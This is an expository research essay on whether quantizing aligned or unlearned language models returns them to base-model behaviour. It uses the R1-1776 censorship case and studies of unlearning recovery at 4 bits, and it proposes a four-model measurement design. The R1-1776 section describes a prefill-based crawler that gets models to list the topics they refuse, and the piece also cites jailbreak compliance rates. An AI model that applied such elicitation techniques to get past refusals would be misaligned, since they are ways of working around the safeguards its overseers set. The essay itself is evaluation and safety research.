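# Measuring whether quantization turns an aligned language model back into its base model

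## The four models to compare, and what convergence would mean

A developer first trains a large language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which does little besides continue the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on example conversations and ratings of replies, until it works as an assistant that answers questions, mostly truthfully, and refuses harmful requests. A model fine-tuned in this way is called an aligned model.

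Quantization is usually the last step. It stores the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in fewer bits to save memory. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) notes that GPT-3 takes up 350 GB at 16 bits per weight, while one Nvidia B200 processor holds 192 GB. Using four bits per weight cuts the size to roughly a quarter, so most chat models that people run on laptops and phones are 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command.

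Fine-tuning tends to shift the base model's weights only slightly, and rounding also shifts them slightly, so rounding might undo the fine-tuning and leave users with something close to the base model. Some researchers already describe their results this way. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes quantized models that revert to unsafe completions, and *DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls the loss of a fine-tuned style "regression toward base-model behavior". Neither team measured a quantized base model, so it is hard to say what the aligned model regressed to.

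### How rounding works

Take four weights from one block: 0.70, 0.23, −0.41 and 0.04. Four bits can encode sixteen whole numbers, from −8 to 7. The usual recipe, which *LQ-LoRA* (2023) sets out, computes a step from the largest weight in the block:

step = largest absolute weight / (2^(bits − 1) − 1) = 0.70 / 7 = 0.10

The quantizer divides each weight by the step and rounds to the nearest whole number, which gives 7, 2, −4 and 0. The file stores those four integers and the step. When the model runs, the software multiplies each integer by the step and gets 0.70, 0.20, −0.40 and 0.00, so the smallest weight has been rounded to zero. If fine-tuning had moved the second weight from 0.20 to 0.23, this rounding would have moved it back to 0.20.

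At 8 bits the divisor is 127 and the step shrinks to about 0.0055, while at 3 bits the divisor is 3 and the step grows to 0.23. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that each extra bit cuts the variance of the rounding error by a factor of about four. One very large weight increases the step for every weight that shares it, so quantizers work on small blocks, each with its own step.

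Several methods and formats come up again and again:

- Round-to-nearest (RTN) is the procedure above, with each weight rounded on its own.
- GPTQ, from Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, rounds a layer's weights in turn and adjusts the ones still waiting, so that the layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible.
- AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that multiply the largest inputs, and scales those weights up before rounding, which shrinks their relative error.
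- NF4, from Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, replaces the even steps with sixteen unevenly spaced levels that suit weights with a bell-shaped distribution.
- GGUF is a file format, and Hugging Face's *GGUF* documentation lists many data types that fit inside it. GGUF builds run in llama.cpp, a program for ordinary computers. Their labels name the rounding: Q4_0 is plain rounding in blocks of 32 weights, while Q4_K_M groups 256 weights into a super-block with extra scales.

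"4-bit" on its own therefore leaves a good deal unsaid. Two 4-bit builds of one model can contain quite different errors.

### Why two models are not enough

The four models are the base model B, the aligned model A, and their quantized versions Q(B) and Q(A), made with the same quantizer and the same settings.

| | Full precision | Quantized |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | B | Q(B) |
| Aligned model | A | Q(A) |

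Most safety studies of quantization compare Q(A) with A. That comparison can show that behaviour changed, but not whether it moved toward the base model. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) gave 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get past a refusal) to the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B. The model complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. Kaya did not test the base model, but if it complies more readily than the chat model, as one would expect, quantization moved the chat model away from its base.

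When a quantized model loses a behaviour it learned in fine-tuning, that is weak evidence that rounding erased the fine-tuning update. *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (2026) examined small models that had memorised planted strings during fine-tuning. An extraction test recovered 0 of 100 strings from the GPTQ build. A model that had never seen the strings would presumably also score zero, so the build resembles its base on this test. Yet the fine-tuning update was almost intact in the weights, with a median per-weight survival ratio of 1.02.

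Adding B to the comparison helps, but Q(B) is also needed because quantization can make both models worse. Suppose A scores 60 on a safety test, and B and Q(A) both score 50. If Q(B) scores 40, quantization has lowered both models' scores by ten points and left the gap between them unchanged. Without Q(B), this result would look like a complete return to the base.

A quantized model can score well below its base. Wee and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety. The base scored 50.3 and the aligned model 62.6. Plain rounding of the aligned model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers that pass through the network) to 4 bits lowered its score to 37.5. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7 to 118, and its average on general tasks fell from 68% to 35%. Rounding had broken the model rather than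 turned it back into a working base.

Some comparisons quantize both the base and the aligned model, though not for refusal. *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a study of how alike a model's repeated answers become after alignment, uses base and aligned models at the same Q4_K_M build as its main control. The closest precedent is *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026), which quantized the base, the controls and fine-tuned models that had indirectly absorbed a preference for pandas. When only the output layer was reduced to 3 bits, that preference fell from 53–56% to 41–42% in the fine-tuned models, while the base went from 16.6% to 16.8%. Because the base barely moved, the fall can't be a general drift that this quantizer causes in every model. Fine-tuning had not changed the output layer, so rounding that layer could not have reset any fine-tuned weights to their base values.

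### The alignment gap and the retained gap

The alignment gap is the difference between A and B on some chosen measure at full precision. The retained gap is the share of it that survives when both models go through the quantizer:

retained gap = (Q(A) − Q(B)) / (A − B)

Each letter stands for that model's score on the same prompts. A value of 1 means quantization kept the whole difference, and 0 means none is left. This ratio is used here for convenience and is not a standard metric. For the panda preference, it is roughly 0.65. It can also exceed 1, as in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, where a 4-bit build made with another quantizer, HQQ, strengthened the preference.

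In a hypothetical example, A refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests and B refuses 10%, so the alignment gap is 80 points. Four outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | Q(A) refuses | Q(B) refuses | Retained gap | Coherent replies, Q(A) and Q(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap kept | 88% | 10% | 0.98 | 98% and 97% |
| Gap partly kept | 52% | 12% | 0.50 | 97% and 96% |
| Convergence | 13% | 12% | 0.01 | 97% and 96% |
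| Collapse | 3% | 2% | 0.01 | 15% and 12% |

Convergence and collapse have the same retained gap and differ only in the last column, so any claim of convergence needs a check that both quantized models still produce sensible text. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) contains a similar case from unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget chosen material. One method seemed to make the model forget almost all of that material, even after 4-bit quantization. But the model's usefulness had dropped to about zero, so it would have passed a test for the absence of any behaviour.

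The four refusal rates belong in the write-up next to the ratio. If Q(A) and Q(B) both refused 50% of prompts, the retained gap would be 0, but the two models would have moved toward each other, so it would be odd to say that the aligned one had turned back into its base. The ratio is also useless when A and B hardly differ, because with such a small denominator, a percentage point or two of noise can change it greatly.

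Yu and colleagues report measurements that allow a close version of this calculation. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on dialogues in a distinctive style and scored the style from 0 to 2. The base scored 0.215 and the fine-tuned model 1.709. After ordinary block-wise 8-bit floating-point quantization, the fine-tuned model scored 1.081. If the unquantized base stands in for Q(B), the retained gap is 0.58. A quantizer that searched for the step size with the smallest squared rounding error left a score of 0.260, or 0.03 of the gap. The general ability score did not fall (1.571, against 1.438 before quantization), so a general collapse does not explain the loss of style.

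This is about as near to convergence as published numbers get, and at 8 bits, which most people regard as safe. Some caution is in order. The behaviour was a style learned from a toy dataset, and refusal may be sturdier. DeepSeek also released the base weights in 8-bit form, and Yu and colleagues converted them to 16 bits before they began. The base therefore already sat on an 8-bit grid, and a search for the smallest error may simply have found that grid again and snapped the fine-tuned weights onto it. If so, the pull towards the base would be weaker in a model whose developer released it at 16 bits. (The same fact makes the missing Q(B) less of a worry here, since requantizing such a base should change it little.)

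### Same rate, different prompts

Two models can refuse the same share of prompts but refuse different ones. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with test accuracy. A model and its quantized copy may both answer 75% of questions correctly, even though 15% of the questions have changed from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. The paper also calculates that if two models both score 60%, the share of questions both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and the same arithmetic applies to refusals.

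In practice, too, the net change in refusals can understate how many responses changed. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) rounds the model's running store of intermediate results, the KV cache, instead of its weights. Qwen-2.5-72B refused 214 of 320 harmful requests at 16 bits and 196 with the cache at 3 bits, a net loss of 18. But it stopped refusing about 31 of the requests it had originally refused (14.5%), so it must have started refusing about 13 others.

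Averages over several models also hide changes in individual models. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the share of harmless prompts that models refused went from 18.6% to 19.1% at 4 bits, pooled over all the models, but one Qwen model's share rose by 22.4 points and another's fell by 15.2.

Testing for convergence therefore means comparing Q(A) and Q(B) prompt by prompt as well as by overall rate. In the invented case where they refuse 13% and 12% of prompts, they could agree on anywhere from 75% to 99% of them. Two models that refused at those rates purely at random would agree on 78%, so 80% agreement would mean very little. Cohen's kappa, which Rababah and colleagues recommend, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0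 is chance. Perfect agreement is an unrealistic standard, because Kaya found that even 8-bit builds, which are near-copies of the original, changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts without any detectable shift in the overall rate.

Giving every model the same prompts also makes the comparison more precise, because the results are paired and differences in prompt difficulty cancel out. In Kaya's Llama test, both builds got the same label on 333 of the 400 prompts, which therefore carry no information about a shift. Only the 16-bit original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit build did on 13, a net difference of 41 prompts, or 10.3 percentage points. By McNemar's test, the chance that 67 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly is about one in two million.

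A confidence interval gives a plausible range for the size of the shift. Kaya drew 400 prompts at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and recomputed the shift. Over 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results were drops of between 6.2 and 14.0 points. The same method can give an interval for the retained gap, as long as each prompt drawn is kept together with its labels for all four models.

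Convergence means that two models differ by little. Failing to find a difference doesn't establish this, because a small test can miss a real one. The researcher has to set an equivalence margin beforehand and show that the interval for the difference fits inside it. Kaya used a margin of 5 points either way and a 90% interval to compare a quantized model with its original. The same test for convergence would compare Q(A) with Q(B), and it would need more prompts than one might expect.

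### Refusal, honesty and harmful compliance

So far "behaviour" has mostly meant refusal. It is really three outcomes, and each needs its own alignment gap and its own retained gap.

A reply can be harmless even if it isn't a refusal. A base model asked for something dangerous may ramble, change the subject or add more requests to the list. In the invented example, B refuses only 10% of harmful requests, but it might give the harmful content in 45% of cases and wander off in the other 45%. The gap in harmful compliance would then be much smaller than the 80-point gap in refusal. The same problem arises with damaged models. Qwen-2.5-72B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 66.9% to 8.8% with its cache at 2 bits, but we can't tell from the refusal rate whether the other replies were dangerous or gibberish. Kaya's judge, a language model that labels replies, therefore had separate labels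 for complying, partly complying, not complying and incoherent.

Refusing more often doesn't always mean a model is better aligned, either. Kaya's 4-bit Llama refused more jailbreaks, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at telling the two apart.

Quantization may again affect honesty differently from other abilities. Kurt's most heavily compressed build of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about 3 bits, fell from 77.6% to 68.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only from 54.8 to 54.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular falsehoods. Kurt tested only the aligned model, so the steady TruthfulQA score could mean either that honesty survives quantization better than arithmetic does or that the base model also scores about 54, leaving no gap to lose.

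## R1-1776: a fine-tuned model whose removed refusals came back after 8-bit quantization

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its thinking before it answers. It refuses many questions about topics that are politically sensitive in China. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity fine-tuned it to answer them and released the result as R1 1776. The fine-tuning seemed to work, but Rager, Wendler and colleagues reported in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) that an 8-bit build of the smaller, 70-billion-parameter version refused such questions again.

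Perplexity's fine-tuning removed refusals instead of adding them as safety training does, but the measurement is the same. DeepSeek's model, called the parent from here on, takes the place of the base model B, and Perplexity's model is A.

### The fine-tune at 16 bits

Perplexity trained R1 1776 on about 40,000 prompts covering roughly 300 censored topics, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. The company tested the result on a fixed set of more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language-model judges estimated how likely a model was to dodge a question or give a sanitized answer, according to the model card for the 671-billion-parameter original, Perplexity's *R1 1776*.

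The 70B version has its own card, Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*. It is a distilled model, meaning a smaller model (here Meta's Llama) trained on the outputs of a larger one. On the censorship test, DeepSeek's own 70B distillation scored 80.53 and Perplexity's scored 0.2. Other scores barely changed, going from 94.5 to 94.8 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 65.2 to 65.05 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The alignment gap at full precision was therefore about 80 points, and with so little change elsewhere, the two models are an unusually good pair for studying what quantization does to a fine-tune.

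### How the search found the refusals

Rager and colleagues built a program, the Iterated Prefill Crawler, that gets a model to name the topics it avoids, instead of starting from a list of sensitive questions. The program uses prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. With a reasoning model, the inserted words go at the start of the thinking passage and lead the model to list forbidden topics.

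The crawler starts from a single generic topic and repeats three steps. It collects the topics the model under test lists, discards near-duplicates, and checks whether the model refuses the rest. To check this, a language model writes six requests for help with each topic. If the model under test refuses at least three of the six, the topic counts as refused and becomes a starting point for the next round. At the end, a language-model judge sorts the refused topics into broader clusters.

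The team first tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B because its safety-training data is public, so they knew which topics the crawler should find. The crawler recovered 31 of 36 topics within 1,000 prompts. The team then ran it on several larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek's 70B distillation and Perplexity's 70B model.

The 8-bit integer (int8) build of Perplexity's R1-1776 refused questions on ten clusters of politically sensitive topics, including Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, and the Chinese political system. The 16-bit version refused none of the ten. When prompted to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit version generated reasoning about the question and described the protests, while the 8-bit version generated an empty thinking passage and an apology for not being able to answer.

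Perplexity's public API behaved similarly. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the API had been serving a quantized build, which censored much more than the unquantized model the company had evaluated during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. The engineer's confirmation is the closest the company has come to a public reply, and neither of its model cards mentions the problem. No one seems to have independently replicated the finding. Rager and colleagues presented the work as a workshop poster at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025.

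### What a fixed test would have missed

According to the engineer, Perplexity tested a different build from the one it shipped. Its test would very likely have caught the problem in the shipped build, since Tiananmen and Taiwan are among the first topics anyone would include.

A fixed test covers the differences its designers expected, so a search is useful when nobody knows what to look for. If someone had tested the 8-bit model with requests about weapons and fraud, it would have refused them, as it should, and the tester would have found nothing odd. The crawler found the topic of Chinese politics without anyone specifying it.

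The crawling method can miss topics because it only finds those a model is able to name. Rager and colleagues compared five places to insert the opening words in Perplexity's model. Inserting them at the start of the thinking passage worked best, finding 16 of 17 topic areas. It missed Chinese historical events, which include Tiananmen, although the main crawl of the 8-bit build did list Tiananmen Square.

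A search also biases the comparison, because its results depend on the model it ran on. The ten clusters are ones that the 8-bit build refused, so that build scores ten out of ten by construction, while the 16-bit model could only refuse as many or fewer. *R1dacted* (2025), which assembled 10,030 prompts around the censorship in R1, shows how much the source of the prompts can matter. DeepSeek-V3, the same company's general-purpose model, which contributed to R1's training, censored only 13.4% of those prompts, a much lower rate than R1's. That figure alone doesn't show how much V3 censors on topics that R1 discusses freely.

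To test convergence, it would make sense to search all four models, pool the topics, write a fixed set of requests from the pool, and give that set to every model. The search would find topics nobody had thought of, and the fixed set would make the results comparable prompt by prompt.

### Did the model go back to its parent?

The published results fill only part of the comparison.

| Model | Score on Perplexity's censorship test | Politically sensitive clusters in the search |
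|---|---|---|
| Parent, 16 bits | 80.53 | Refused, but precision uncertain |
| Parent, 8 bits | None published | Refused, if this was the build tested |
| Perplexity's 70B, 16 bits | 0.2 | Refused none of the ten |
| Perplexity's 70B, 8 bits | None published | Refused ten |

The paper gives conflicting descriptions of the precision of the parent, DeepSeek's model. The main results table marks only Perplexity's model as 8-bit. The appendix describes all three 70B models as 8-bit, then labels the list of topics from DeepSeek's model as 16-bit. Either way, the search covered the parent at one precision at most, so it can't show how quantization affected it.

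It would be surprising if an 8-bit parent stopped refusing these topics, given how heavily it censors at 16 bits. 

So Q(A) and Q(B) probably agree on most of the ten clusters. That agreement doesn't show that they refuse equally often, because a topic counts as refused whether the model refuses three of six requests or all six. The 8-bit build could refuse half as many requests on a topic as its parent and still get the same result.

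The threshold can hide refusals at the low end too. If the 16-bit model refused one request in five on each of ten topics, each topic would reach three refusals out of six only about 10% of the time, and the model would score zero out of ten in roughly one attempt in three. The contrast between ten and none is too sharp, and too well supported by the engineer's account, to attribute to luck. But it doesn't give a refusal rate for either build, and Rager and colleagues published no repeat crawls or intervals. The two builds also weren't tested on a shared list of requests, so nobody can count flips or calculate a retained gap.

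The form of the refusal is the best evidence that the quantized model returned to its parent's behaviour. DeepSeek's model typically refuses by closing its thinking passage at once and apologising. In a balanced set of 300 of its replies, Rager and colleagues found the empty passage in 96% of the refusals. The 8-bit Perplexity model's reply about Tiananmen followed the same pattern and used the same wording in its apology. But this is only one published transcript, and DeepSeek's model also skips its thinking before some ordinary short answers.

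Other results suggest that not all of the refusals came back. The 8-bit build answered prompts about protests, subversive content, drugs, academic dishonesty, workplace issues and environmental destruction, all of which the parent refused.

Those answers also suggest that 8-bit rounding did not simply make the model more inclined to refuse everything. The result for Llama-3.3-70B supports this too, since the appendix lists that model as 8-bit and it refused none of the politically sensitive clusters. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, the pooled rate of refusals on harmless prompts rose by only one point at 8 bits, and the largest change in any one model, 3.6 points, was not significant. Those models were much smaller and answered different questions, so a general rise in refusals is still possible here, but it looks unlikely.

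### Why the refusals might have come back

*The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* is a forum post about the case. Its author and readers offered several explanations but tested none of them.

One reader pointed out that DeepSeek trained R1 in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, so quantizing might partly restore the original weights. A similar concern applies to Yu and colleagues' experiment, where the base weights of DeepSeek-V3 were already on an 8-bit grid. The reader's explanation could apply to the 671B version of R1 1776, but it doesn't fit the 70B model, which has Llama's architecture and 16-bit weights. Distillation trains the smaller model on the larger model's outputs without copying its weights, so there is no reason to expect the smaller model's weights to lie on DeepSeek's grid. Also, int8 levels are evenly spaced and FP8 levels are not,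 so rounding to int8 would not generally produce FP8 values.

Another reader suggested that the fine-tuning had moved the weights by less than the rounding step, so rounding undid it. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that this often happens when a change is under half a step. But the steps are small at 8 bits. For the same block of weights, the 4-bit step is about eighteen times as large, and the fine-tuning update in *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* survived 4-bit rounding. Perplexity's update may have been much smaller, since it had to change one kind of answer without affecting the model's mathematics, but nobody has published its size.

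This explanation also depends on which model Perplexity started from. Undoing the update would bring the refusals back if Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek's 70B distillation, but not if it trained plain Llama on the outputs of R1 1776, because plain Llama answered these questions. The DeepSeek-style apology and Perplexity's choice of DeepSeek's distillation as the comparison on its model card both make the first case more likely.

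The post's author guessed instead that the update survived but the behaviour it produced was so brittle that a small numerical error broke it. *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* offers some indirect support. Rounding changed at most 0.3% of the tokens that its fine-tuned models predicted with near certainty, so the damage fell mainly on less certain predictions. If Perplexity's model was only slightly more likely to answer than to refuse, a small error could make it start refusing, and the rest of the reply would follow from there.

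Skipping the thinking passage probably would not cause the refusals by itself. When Rager and colleagues forced DeepSeek's model to skip it on 100 harmless requests, the model refused only three. If brittleness explains why the refusals came back, Perplexity's model must still have had a tendency to refuse these particular topics, which the fine-tuning had suppressed but not removed.

A researcher should be able to tell the two explanations apart, because the weights of both 70B models are public. The researcher could quantize both models with the same 8-bit quantizer and count how many of the weights that fine-tuning changed become equal. If most do, rounding erased the update. If few do, the researcher could add random noise about as large as the rounding error to the 16-bit Perplexity model and ask it about Tiananmen again. If it refused, that would suggest the fine-tune was brittle, because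 random noise doesn't tend to push weights back to their old values.

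## Unlearned models that remember again at 4 bits: when rounding erases a fine-tune

In at least one well-documented case, rounding seems to have undone a fine-tune. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that after 4-bit quantization, unlearned models could again recite much of the text they should have forgotten. They also quantized the models from before unlearning, so this is one of the few studies with results for all four models. Here, B is the model before unlearning and A is the unlearned model.

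### Forgetting Harry Potter

Zhang and colleagues used MUSE, a public benchmark that supplies two 7-billion-parameter models and the text each should forget. One model was trained on BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter novels.

The team tried two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent (GA) runs training in reverse to make the text to be forgotten less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as answers to avoid, and limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. Either method can wreck a model, so researchers usually also train it on related material it should remember (GDR) or penalise changes in its predictions on that material (KLR).

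The main test feeds the model the opening of a passage and scores how closely its continuation matches the real text, with 100 for a perfect match. MUSE also supplies a retrained model that never saw the text to be forgotten, which shows what real ignorance scores. These are the results for the novels with round-to-nearest quantization:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Retained gap at 4 bits |
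|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | |
| GA with GDR | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 0.68 |
| GA with KLR | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 0.11 |
| NPO with GDR | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 0.19 |
| NPO with KLR | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 0.16 |
| Never saw the novels | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 | |

The unlearned models scored within a point of their full-precision versions at 8 bits, but at 4 bits three of the four recovered most of the unlearned text.

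Rounding restored recall of the news articles even more completely. After NPO with KLR, the 4-bit model scored 34.1 for reciting articles, and the 4-bit original scored 34.2. On questions about material the model should have kept, unlearning had cut its score from 55.2 to 33.3, but the 4-bit version scored 48.8, against 48.2 for the 4-bit original. Rounding therefore undid the side effects of unlearning as well as the unlearning itself, which general damage would not do. The published scores are averages without intervals, so we can't tell from them whether the two 4-bit models recited the same passages.

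The news results also show that a low retained gap doesn't always mean unlearning was lost. At 8 bits the retained gap was only 0.57 to 0.70, though the unlearned models had hardly changed. The gap shrank because the original model got worse at reciting articles, with its score falling from 58.4 to 40.8.

GPTQ and AWQ gave about the same 4-bit scores as plain rounding on the news articles. But Zhang and colleagues compared both with the original model quantized by plain rounding, so neither has a matching Q(B).

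One of their smaller experiments more closely resembles training a model to refuse. Using a different benchmark, about famous people, they trained a model to reply that it did not know the answer. Its score on questions about those people fell from 76.4 to 25.7, then rose to 47.3 when the model was quantized to 4 bits. Rounding therefore reversed about 43% of the drop from the unquantized original's score.

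### What the 83% means

People who quote this study usually say that unlearned models keep 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites the second figure as "up to 83% recovery", but 83% is an average over the methods that include a constraint, and several individual results are higher.

The 83% almost certainly compares the unlearned model at 4 bits with the original model at 4 bits, whose memory scores rounding has already lowered. Zhang and colleagues don't show the calculation, but one can approximate it from their tables. Dividing each unlearned model's score by the original's score at the same precision, then averaging over both datasets and both memory tests, gives 23% at full precision and 86% at 4 bits. Dividing the 4-bit scores by the full-precision original's scores gives only 62%. Comparing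 models at the same precision is right for a test of convergence, but the result doesn't mean that 83% of the original knowledge came back.

The tables are also not entirely consistent. A later table gives GA with KLR a full-precision score of 23.8 on the novels instead of 13.0, with the same 75.6 at 4 bits. Using the higher figure would raise the retained gap only from 0.11 to 0.13.

### When a weight rounds back to its old value

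Zhang and colleagues blame the size of the weight changes, which unlearning keeps small to avoid damaging the rest of the model.

Suppose B and A have the same rounding step s, and fine-tuning raised one weight by δ. Rounding sends every weight within an interval of width s to the same value. The weight therefore ends up the same in Q(A) and Q(B) unless an interval boundary lies between its old and new values. If the old value is equally likely to be anywhere in its interval, then

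chance of crossing a boundary = δ / s, when δ is smaller than s

Papers on the subject often give a threshold instead. Zhang and colleagues write that a change must exceed the quantization step, while *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) counts the edited weights that moved by at least half a step. Neither threshold is exact for a single weight. A weight just below a rounding boundary crosses it after a tiny increase, while one just above can increase by most of a step without reaching the next boundary.

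For a block whose largest weight is 0.70, as in the earlier example, the step is 0.10 at 4 bits and about 0.0055 at 8 bits. The chances of crossing are then:

| Change from fine-tuning | 4 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 0.0005 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 0.005 | 5% | 91% |

The top row is realistic for unlearning. *QUAIL* measured an average weight change of 0.0000297 after unlearning news articles from Llama-2-7B, and 83% of the weights had not changed. More than 99.9% of the weights in the 4-bit unlearned model matched those in the 4-bit original.

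That overlap is higher than an ordinary 4-bit build would produce, because *QUAIL* used a single step for a whole weight matrix or model, and its 4-bit step was 0.268. Quantizers that work in small blocks use much finer steps. For Llama-3.1-8B, Sadhu and colleagues put the narrowest gap between NF4 levels at 0.00084 and found that unlearning changes were 47 to 828 times smaller than that gap. They conclude that such changes round to zero, but by the rule above, between 0.1% and 2% of the weights should still cross a rounding boundary.

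### A few crossings can be enough

A weight that crosses a boundary moves by a full step, which is far more than fine-tuning moved it. This overshoot makes up for the weights that don't move. If 1,000 weights each rise by 0.001 and the step is 0.10, about ten cross a boundary, and each of those rises by 0.10. The total rise is 1.0 before rounding and about 1.0 after.

But the number of crossings is partly luck. Each output of a layer sums many weights multiplied by their inputs, often 4,096 in a model the size of Llama-2-7B. Suppose fine-tuning raised all 4,096 weights by 0.0005. At 4 bits, about 20 would cross, give or take 4 or 5, so the output would still reflect the change fairly well. If fine-tuning raised them by only 0.00003, about one would cross, give or take one, so chance variation would be about as large as the change and would obscure it.

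At 8 bits, the same change would produce about 22 crossings. This fits the Harry Potter results, where unlearning survived at 8 bits and mostly disappeared at 4. It also means Q(A) can share more than 99% of its weights with Q(B) and still behave like A. The calculation is rough, because real changes vary in size and direction and weights are not spread evenly within their intervals. But it explains how a fine-tuning update can survive on average, as it did in *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal*, even though most individual weights round back.

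Making the changes larger tests the explanation more directly. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, from 0.00001 to 0.0001, and updated only the parts of the model most involved in the text. After GA with KLR, the model's score for reciting Harry Potter was 16.6 at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* also succeeded with larger, more concentrated changes. Both results support the step-size explanation, although larger updates may also change what the model learns.

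*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) offers a different explanation for why some unlearning survives rounding. On this account, training can bring a model to a region where small weight changes in any direction barely affect what it has forgotten. Rounding then does little harm even if it adds a lot of error. This explanation is close to the idea of a brittle fine-tune, and the two accounts could both be right.

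Refusal training may well be more robust than unlearning. The MUSE models also learned Harry Potter through fine-tuning, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data that Zhang and colleagues used to remove it. That fine-tuning largely survived 4-bit rounding. The gap in reciting the novels between the model that learned them and the model that never saw them was 85.5 points at full precision and 71.7 at 4 bits, a retained gap of 0.84. The same quantizer erased most of the unlearning, so a low learning rate alone doesn't mean that rounding will erase a fine-tune. The retained gap for the news articles was only 0.42, however, so fine-tuned knowledge doesn't always survive rounding.

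### Could this explain an 8-bit build?

The step-size explanation now looks unlikely for R1-1776, whose refusals returned in an int8 build. Unlearning makes tiny changes to the weights, and it survived at 8 bits. Most of R1-1776's weights could still have rounded back to the base model's values if Perplexity's update was even smaller, or if the quantizer was unusually coarse, for example with one step size for a whole matrix. Nobody has published enough about the build to rule this out.

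Yu and colleagues saw a style disappear from DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits, but this is a weak counterexample because they used FP8, which is finer than int8 for very small weights but coarser for large ones. In their version of FP8, neighbouring levels at the top of the range are about 7% of the largest value apart, compared with 0.8% in int8. DeepSeek's base weights also already lay on an FP8 grid, which may have helped erase the style.

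### Choosing the step to protect the fine-tune

Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a base weight of 5.0 that fine-tuning raises to 5.3. Rounding to the nearest whole number returns it to 5.0, with a squared error of 0.09. Rounding up to 6.0 would keep some trace of the update but has a squared error of 0.49, so a quantizer that minimises error will erase the update.

The example works because the base weight is exactly on a level. If the base weight were 5.3 and fine-tuning raised it to 5.6, rounding would give 5 and 6, turning a change of 0.3 into a change of 1. Rounding moves a weight to the nearest level, which is usually not its base value. In DeepSeek-V3 the nearest level probably was the base value, so the example fits that experiment better than it fits most models.

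Delta-Aware Quantization tries a range of step sizes and keeps the one that best preserves the changes fine-tuning made to the weights. It can measure this in two ways. The sign preservation rate is the share of weights that stay on the same side of their base value, above or below, after the fine-tuned model is quantized. Cosine similarity treats the changes to all the weights as a single vector and compares its direction before and after quantization, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite.

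These are their results for FP8 with block-wise steps. The last column is the style score, which was 0.215 for the base model and 1.709 for the unquantized fine-tuned model.

| How the quantizer chose the step | Distance from A's weights | Sign preservation | Cosine similarity | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the largest weight (standard) | 48,641 | 54.5% | 0.239 | 1.081 |
| Search for the smallest error | 28,634 | 52.3% | 0.235 | 0.260 |
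| Search for the best sign preservation, medium range | 66,939 | 77.3% | 0.363 | 1.718 |
| Search for the best sign preservation, narrow range | 69,786 | 82.3% | 0.408 | 1.571 |

The build with weights closest to A behaved least like A. Protecting the signs fully restored the style but moved the weights farther from A, so the usual goal of minimizing rounding error can make a fine-tune's behavior harder to preserve.

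The new measures do not reliably predict behaviour either. The standard build and the smallest-error build had almost the same cosine similarity, but one scored four times as high on style as the other. The build that best preserved both signs and direction did not have the best style score, but that smaller difference may be noise, since the result comes from one model and has no confidence intervals.

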